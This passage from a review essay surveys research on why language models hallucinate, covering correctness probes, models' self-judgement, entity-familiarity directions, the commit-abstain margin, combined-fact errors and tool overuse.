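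Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When fine-tuned on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors.

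The first version of this training could still be useful. If its refusal rates held across all the questions, the model would avoid about 6,450 of its 8,787 errors and lose about 1,030 correct answers. Most of the remaining errors about well-known people would be the kind readers are least likely to question.

### What the labels build into the result

Cheang and colleagues block attention from the person's name both to define the two types of error and to analyse how they arise. By definition, associated errors depend on that attention at least as much as the average correct answer does, so it is unsurprising that both depend on it strongly. The researchers acknowledge this. As a further check, they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and found that these also mattered for both correct answers and associated errors.

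The same overlap affects the detection results. The labels group together errors that depend only weakly on the name, so a probe that measures this dependence should do well on that group. The boundary is also somewhat arbitrary, because the threshold is an average, and many correct answers must fall below it and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong.

The poor results on associated errors are harder to attribute to the labels. Selecting these errors makes them resemble correct answers in how much they depend on the subject, but it does not remove a separate signal of truth. If the hidden states contained a strong signal of this kind, the probes should have detected it. The AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is above chance, which suggests that some signal remains. A better probe might detect more, since this one used only the last layer, and Orgad and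 colleagues often got their best results from the middle and later layers.

### Correctness and the model's own verdict

Another possibility is that a correctness probe detects whether the model would say its answer was right if asked. The model's judgement usually matches the truth, so ordinary test results can't show which of the two the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where they conflict.

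Lu tested four models trained as assistants (Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) on 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 (the correct product is 196) and then gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86, so the answer was wrong but endorsed.

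The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model received the question about its belief. Lu averaged them within four groups, which the table labels A to D, and computed two directions:

W_verdict = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

W_correct = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

W_verdict compares endorsed answers with rejected ones of the same correctness, and W_correct compares right answers with wrong ones that received the same verdict. To score an answer on either direction, one multiplies its hidden state by that direction, number by number, and adds the results. In an invented example with hidden states of two numbers, W_verdict = (8, 0) and W_correct = (4, 2).

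| Group | Average hidden state | Score on W_verdict | Score on W_correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and endorsed | (6, 1) | 48 | 26 |
| B: right but rejected | (−2, 1) | −16 | −6 |
| C: wrong but endorsed | (2, −1) | 16 | 6 |
| D: wrong and rejected | (−6, −1) | −48 | −26 |

In groups B and C, even W_correct gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one, because its score rises with both correctness and endorsement, and endorsement changes it more. A test that included only groups A and D would make both directions look like perfect detectors of truth.

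Lu computed the directions on one subject and tested them on conflicting cases (groups B and C) from the other subject. The table gives the AUROC of W_verdict for predicting the verdict and of W_correct for predicting correctness, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Verdict, maths to films | Verdict, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
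| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The verdict direction transferred in every test, while the correctness direction always scored below chance. In these cases the model rejected every right answer, so an AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is the same as 0.70 for the verdict, and the correctness direction was mostly tracking the verdict.

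Even without transfer, on new questions from the same subject, W_correct predicted correctness above chance in only one of eight tests, Llama on mathematics. Lu also tried contrasting all right answers with all wrong ones, ignoring the verdicts as an ordinary probe does. In all eight transfers, this contrast ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu controlled for the length and probability of the responses, and disappeared when Lu shuffled the labels.

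The models' verdicts, which these directions followed, were often wrong, so a probe that reproduces them would repeat their mistakes. In the selected mathematics pairs, Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 93% of its right answers but also 75% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B rejected two thirds of its right answers about films.

Lu fitted a statistical model to all four groups, comparing answers to the same question, to estimate the effects of correctness and the verdict separately. Correctness still raised the score on W_correct in every transfer, with coefficients between 0.10 and 0.23, but the verdict had a larger effect, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.69. Correctness also raises the score in the invented example, where the right endorsed answer scores 26 and the wrong one 6.

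The experiment covers a narrow set of cases. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, and Lu kept only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly and then judged with high confidence. For OLMo, this left 362 of the 5,549 mathematics problems. The selection excluded questions that a model always gets wrong, which include many of the most troublesome errors. Lu also tested only simple differences between averages, so a more complex probe, or one trained for a particular subject, might separate correct answers from incorrect ones better. Tests on two multiple-choice benchmarks gave the same pattern, but Lu supplied the answer letters in those tests instead of letting the models choose them.

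### Hidden truth or familiarity

Orgad and colleagues found that a probe can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, which supports the view that models encode truths they don't express. Lu's results don't contradict this, because Orgad and colleagues compared hidden states with the answer a model generates most often, while Lu compared them with the model's reply when asked about an answer. A model might usually generate "Sydney" as the capital of Australia but reject it when asked whether it is correct. A probe that followed the model's verdict would then correctly choose "Canberra", and its improvement over the model's usual answer would look like access to hidden truth, even though the model would give the same verdict if asked.

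Familiarity explains more of the evidence, including why page views detect unassociated errors about as well as a probe, why associated errors are so hard to detect, and perhaps why Azaria and Mitchell's classifier labelled so many of OPT's own false sentences as true. It doesn't explain why probes did better than P(True) in Orgad and colleagues' tests, or why Lu found a small effect of correctness even among answers with the same verdict. Hidden states therefore probably contain some information about correctness beyond recall and endorsement, but current evidence doesn't show a general signal of truth that a probe trained on one subject could use on another.

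If nearly all the training text repeated a false claim, the model would have little basis for distinguishing it from a fact, and a probe of its hidden states would have little to detect. The model would have more basis for detecting a mistake about Obama's birthplace, because the training data almost certainly contains the right answer many times.

The signals inside a model may also serve different purposes. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, whereas calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. This fits Lu's finding that a model's readiness to stand by an answer does not always match whether the answer is right.

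Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction and checking whether the answers improve. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that tried this on two assistant models and found that accuracy did not rise consistently.

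## Why a model answers when it holds signs that it should not

Probes show that a model's hidden states contain some information about whether its answer is right, but the model often gives the wrong answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues described a similar gap in their 2023 survey, writing that models seem to use knowledge "unconsciously" and cannot accurately control their use of internal or external knowledge. They cite no experiment for this remark, which comes from a passage on how well models use stored facts and retrieved documents.

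The passage is best read as a claim about function: models lack a reliable process for deciding when and how to use the information they have stored. It does not discuss whether models have experiences, and the survey puts "unconsciously" in quotation marks. Researchers can test whether a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, whether it can choose between its stored information and a supplied text, and whether it withholds an answer when it has no basis for one.

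### Judgements before and after answering

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested all three in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*. Three of its nine authors also wrote the survey. The researchers asked each model whether it could answer a question or would give up, had it answer regardless, and then asked whether its answer was correct. They repeated the test with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

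| Model | Right answers | Questions given up | Own answers judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 15.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4 with documents | 43.6% | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT | 33.4% | 57.4% | 84.4% |
| ChatGPT with documents | 39.4% | 26.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2 | 16.6% | 6.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 with documents | 33.4% | 24.8% | 5.2% |

An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so the true accuracy was probably somewhat higher. Even so, GPT-4 was far too confident and gave up too rarely. When it did give up, it tended to do so on questions it would have got wrong. The published figures imply that it would have correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it gave up on, compared with 39% of the others. ChatGPT gave up much more often but less selectively, and would have correctly answered about 26% of the questions it gave up on.

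GPT-4's verdicts on its finished answers were less useful. By a similar calculation, about 35% of the answers it judged correct were correct, compared with about 28% of those it rejected. Giving Llama 2 documents doubled its accuracy, but the share of its answers that it judged correct fell to almost zero.

Documents did not always help, either. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, they lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 69.0%. Ren, Wang and colleagues inspected questions that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had answered correctly from memory but wrongly with documents, and found that many of the errors came from extracting the wrong content.

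These results come from 2023 models and cover what the models write when asked about their knowledge, which may differ from what their hidden states contain.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked inside a model for signs that it recognises a name in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

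The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between. For each direction, they then computed a separation score:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f is the share of entities for which the direction is active at the last token of the name. A direction that is active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They selected the direction with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. To find a direction for unknown entities, they reversed the two terms and repeated the selection.

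The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The "known" direction was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" one was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and for "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" direction was also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of Gemma 2's assistant version:

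h(new) = h + αd

where h is the hidden state, d is the direction and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that no component could write to this direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly overall, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

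The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, which makes this a strong intervention. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction gives better evidence than adding it that the model normally uses it when refusing. The researchers found the directions with autoencoders trained on the pre-trained model, so assistant training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of refusing. Adding the "unknown" direction also weakened attention from the heads that normally retrieve facts about the subject.

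Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. By default, the model declines questions about unfamiliar subjects, but components that respond to known entities suppress this behaviour. The model declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. It began to make things up once the researchers injected a signal of familiarity, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

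According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the mechanism can also misfire without an intervention when the model recognises a name but has stored little else about the person. For example, a scientist's name might appear in hundreds of author lists while their birthplace appears nowhere. Recognising the name would then suppress the model's default of declining to answer, and the model would write a plausible birthplace.

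Recognising a name is therefore a poor test of whether the model has stored the requested fact. The signal can also be more specific to that fact. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), probes from the middle layers onwards accurately separated questions that a model answered correctly in every sample from those it got wrong in every sample. Questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time are probably harder to classify. The signal in these studies concerns stored knowledge, which fits Cheang and colleagues' argument that internal signals mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

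### The margin between answering and abstaining

A signal of ignorance has no effect on the reply unless it outweighs everything that favours an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this balance just before a model writes its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin for an input x is

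Δ(x) = z(c*) − z(a*)

where z(c*) is the highest logit among the tokens that begin an answer and z(a*) is the highest among those that begin an abstention. If these are 16.0 and 14.5, the margin is 1.5 and the model will tend to answer. A negative margin favours abstaining.

A model's components add their outputs together, so the margin is a sum of their contributions. In one of the paper's cases, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model answered "Yes", although the benchmark labels the question unanswerable.

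| Source of the contribution | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Nine other listed components that favoured answering | +4.35 |
| Ten listed components that favoured abstaining | −8.09 |
| Rest of the model | +3.41 |
| Margin | +7.94 |

At this margin, the strongest answer token was about 2,800 times as probable as the strongest abstention token. Without layer 19's contribution, and with the others unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33, which slightly favours abstaining. The two largest contributions towards abstaining came later, in layers 21 and 27.

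The case also shows a weakness in the labels. Many readers would accept "Yes" as a reasonable answer to that question, so a model that gives it has not clearly hallucinated.

### Ten models and three benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They sampled 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes passages that don't answer the question, and MuSiQue includes questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

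The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, and it beat chance in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each attention head and feed-forward network an adjustable gate that scales its output. They trained the gates twice to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. The components whose gates resisted the pressure formed the "commit-abstain circuit", about 5% of a typical model's components.

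Contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. Their running total then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and fell too late to change the outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues describe components as promoting either commitment or abstention, and report that the first kind is more common in earlier layers. The labels are less certain than this pattern across layers. A component that pushes towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions helps to separate them from answerable ones, so the procedure would keep its gate open and label it "commitment-promoting". Consistent with this, removing the components with that label changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering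 to abstaining.

Amplifying components had effects closer to what their labels predict. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components up to threefold raised the rate of wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting ones lowered it to 19.7%, but also made the models decline more questions they should have answered. Even multiplying the abstention-promoting components by 1,000 left most of the wrong answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the corrective signal is too weak, although a change that large overwhelms everything else in the hidden state.

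### Failure of control or failure of knowledge

If a model answers a question that its internal signals indicate is unanswerable, more knowledge would not necessarily help, because the fault is in how the signal affects the decision to answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call such hallucinations a failure of control rather than knowledge.

An average AUROC of 0.811 means that the margin is usually lower for unanswerable questions, but the warning may still be absent for a particular wrong answer. The better test is whether another program can use the warning to make a better decision.

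The researchers trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components, which raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4% on the decision to answer or abstain. A network of the same design trained on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, reached 79.2%, which suggests that much of the information is also available outside the circuit. The small network also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two benchmarks it had not been trained on.

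Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, as the share of answerable questions the models declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published figures imply equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share of unanswerable questions they answered must have fallen only from about 30% to 25%. A stricter threshold would have prevented more wrong answers but left more needless refusals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models use their internal signals poorly, both when they answer and when they decline, but weaker evidence that most hallucinations occur despite a clear internal warning.

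The gain was also largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. Questions that nobody can answer may differ in style from ordinary factual ones, and a classifier could learn that difference. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a real person. It is still unknown whether the same circuit governs those errors.

### Separate facts and combined questions

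A model can also have the right facts and fail to combine them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives details that fit both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist is being described. In the paper's simplest example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given that the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

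The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. If a model answers both questions correctly but picks the wrong scientist, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the error. The table gives results without search or other tools.

| Model | Wrong choices, names only | Wrong choices, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both separate answers right |
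|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |

In five of these seven settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Knowledge still mattered, since Claude with low reasoning chose wrongly on 19% of questions when both separate answers were right and on 40% otherwise. Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions.

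Claude and DeepSeek made far fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, perhaps because this let them retrieve the two facts one at a time. GPT-5.2 improved only a little, and Gemini did slightly worse.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors occur when a particular person is linked to an attribute, such as a prize or an institution, so often in the training data that the association overrides the deciding fact. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. A simple preference for famous names does not fit the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

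They then tested whether detectors could catch such errors in answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and *SelfCheckGPT* 0.58, both close to guessing. Both methods look for disagreement between samples, which is of little use here because the model often picks the same wrong scientist every time. The best of three methods based on hidden states reached 0.66. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. The program had information that the other methods lacked, so its higher score is little evidence that its technique is better. But the score is consistent with the earlier finding that the models made almost no errors when they received the profiles themselves.

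Models can make errors even when the prompt contains all the information they need. A second test showed this with choices between two everyday actions. In the paper's opening example, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the user needs to bring the car to wash it. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rates were 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning, 16.2% for Claude, 8.8% for GPT and 3.6% for Gemini. The researchers designed the questions to cause this kind of error, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

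### Answers that stay below the surface

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stored answers among the tokens that a model ranks highly but does not choose. A model asked for the capital of Washington state might write "Seattle" while giving a high probability to "Olympia", the right answer. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five tokens 57.9% of the time.

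The second figure probably overstates how much the model has stored. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Finland" would match "Ireland". Even with a stricter rule, a right answer ranked fifth could be one of several plausible guesses.

In a second experiment, the prompt allowed the models to reply "unsure", and the researchers then blocked the tokens for that reply. For popular subjects in DBpedia, this raised Llama 3 70B's share of right answers from 11.2% to 23.0% and Llama 3 8B's from 9.8% to 13.6%. The models had therefore abstained on some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Most of the larger model's answers were still not right, so blocking "unsure" would be a poor remedy for hallucination.

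The same misjudgement appears when a model can use tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for solving mathematical problems. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. Six leading commercial models averaged 0.53 tool calls per simple problem and 0.58 per hard one, so they hardly adjusted their tool use to their own ability.

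With access to tools, these models' average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. Part of each change may be a statistical effect. The researchers had selected the simple problems for high scores without tools and the hard ones for low scores, so a second round would tend to give lower scores on the simple problems and higher scores on the hard ones.

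A finer measurement used 1,024 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 tool calls on average for problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time, but it often made none for problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a mistaken estimate of what the model can do without tools. The problems test calculation more than factual memory, but a model deciding whether to search for a fact faces a similar choice.

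### Evidence of monitoring and of better control

Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials. It could not have found the concept by reading the conversation, because the concept did not appear there. However, detecting an injected concept is different from detecting that a fact is missing.

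Kumaran's experiment bears more directly on withholding answers. In it, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later abstain. A confidence signal therefore seems to influence the decision, even though the signal is not very accurate.

Training can also improve the decision. Gekhman and colleagues found this when they taught a model to reply "I don't know", and Yang and colleagues found it when they trained models to choose which problems to attempt. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers that used fewer tools, which cut its tool use by 82.8% and slightly raised its accuracy.

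They also found that rewarding only the final answer during reinforcement learning increased tool calls by 65%. When the reward also depended on efficiency, calls fell by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy. Much of the poor control therefore results from what developers reward, just as tests that give no credit for abstaining encourage models to answer.

Training helps less when a model has a strong but misleading association, as the refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues showed.

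### How much of the remark still holds

A model's knowledge of its own limits can affect its answers, so "unconsciously" is misleading if it implies otherwise. Removing one direction from Gemma 2 sharply reduced its refusals, so the model had been using a signal of unfamiliarity. The signal is crude, because a model can recognise a name without having stored the fact in question.

The survey's doubts about control were well founded for models of 2023, and they still apply to many open models on questions that have no answer. But they are out of date as a general statement about withholding answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience imply that about 95% or more of the answers it gave were right, which a model that abstained at random could not achieve. Some current systems can evidently withhold most of the answers they would get wrong, at least on closed-book factual questions.

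The claim about choosing between internal and external knowledge has held up best. When Sun, Bai and Dredze told GPT-5.2 to ignore either the passage or its own memory, that source still affected its answers. Abstaining more often would not fix this, because in both cases the right answer was available and the instructions stated which source to use.
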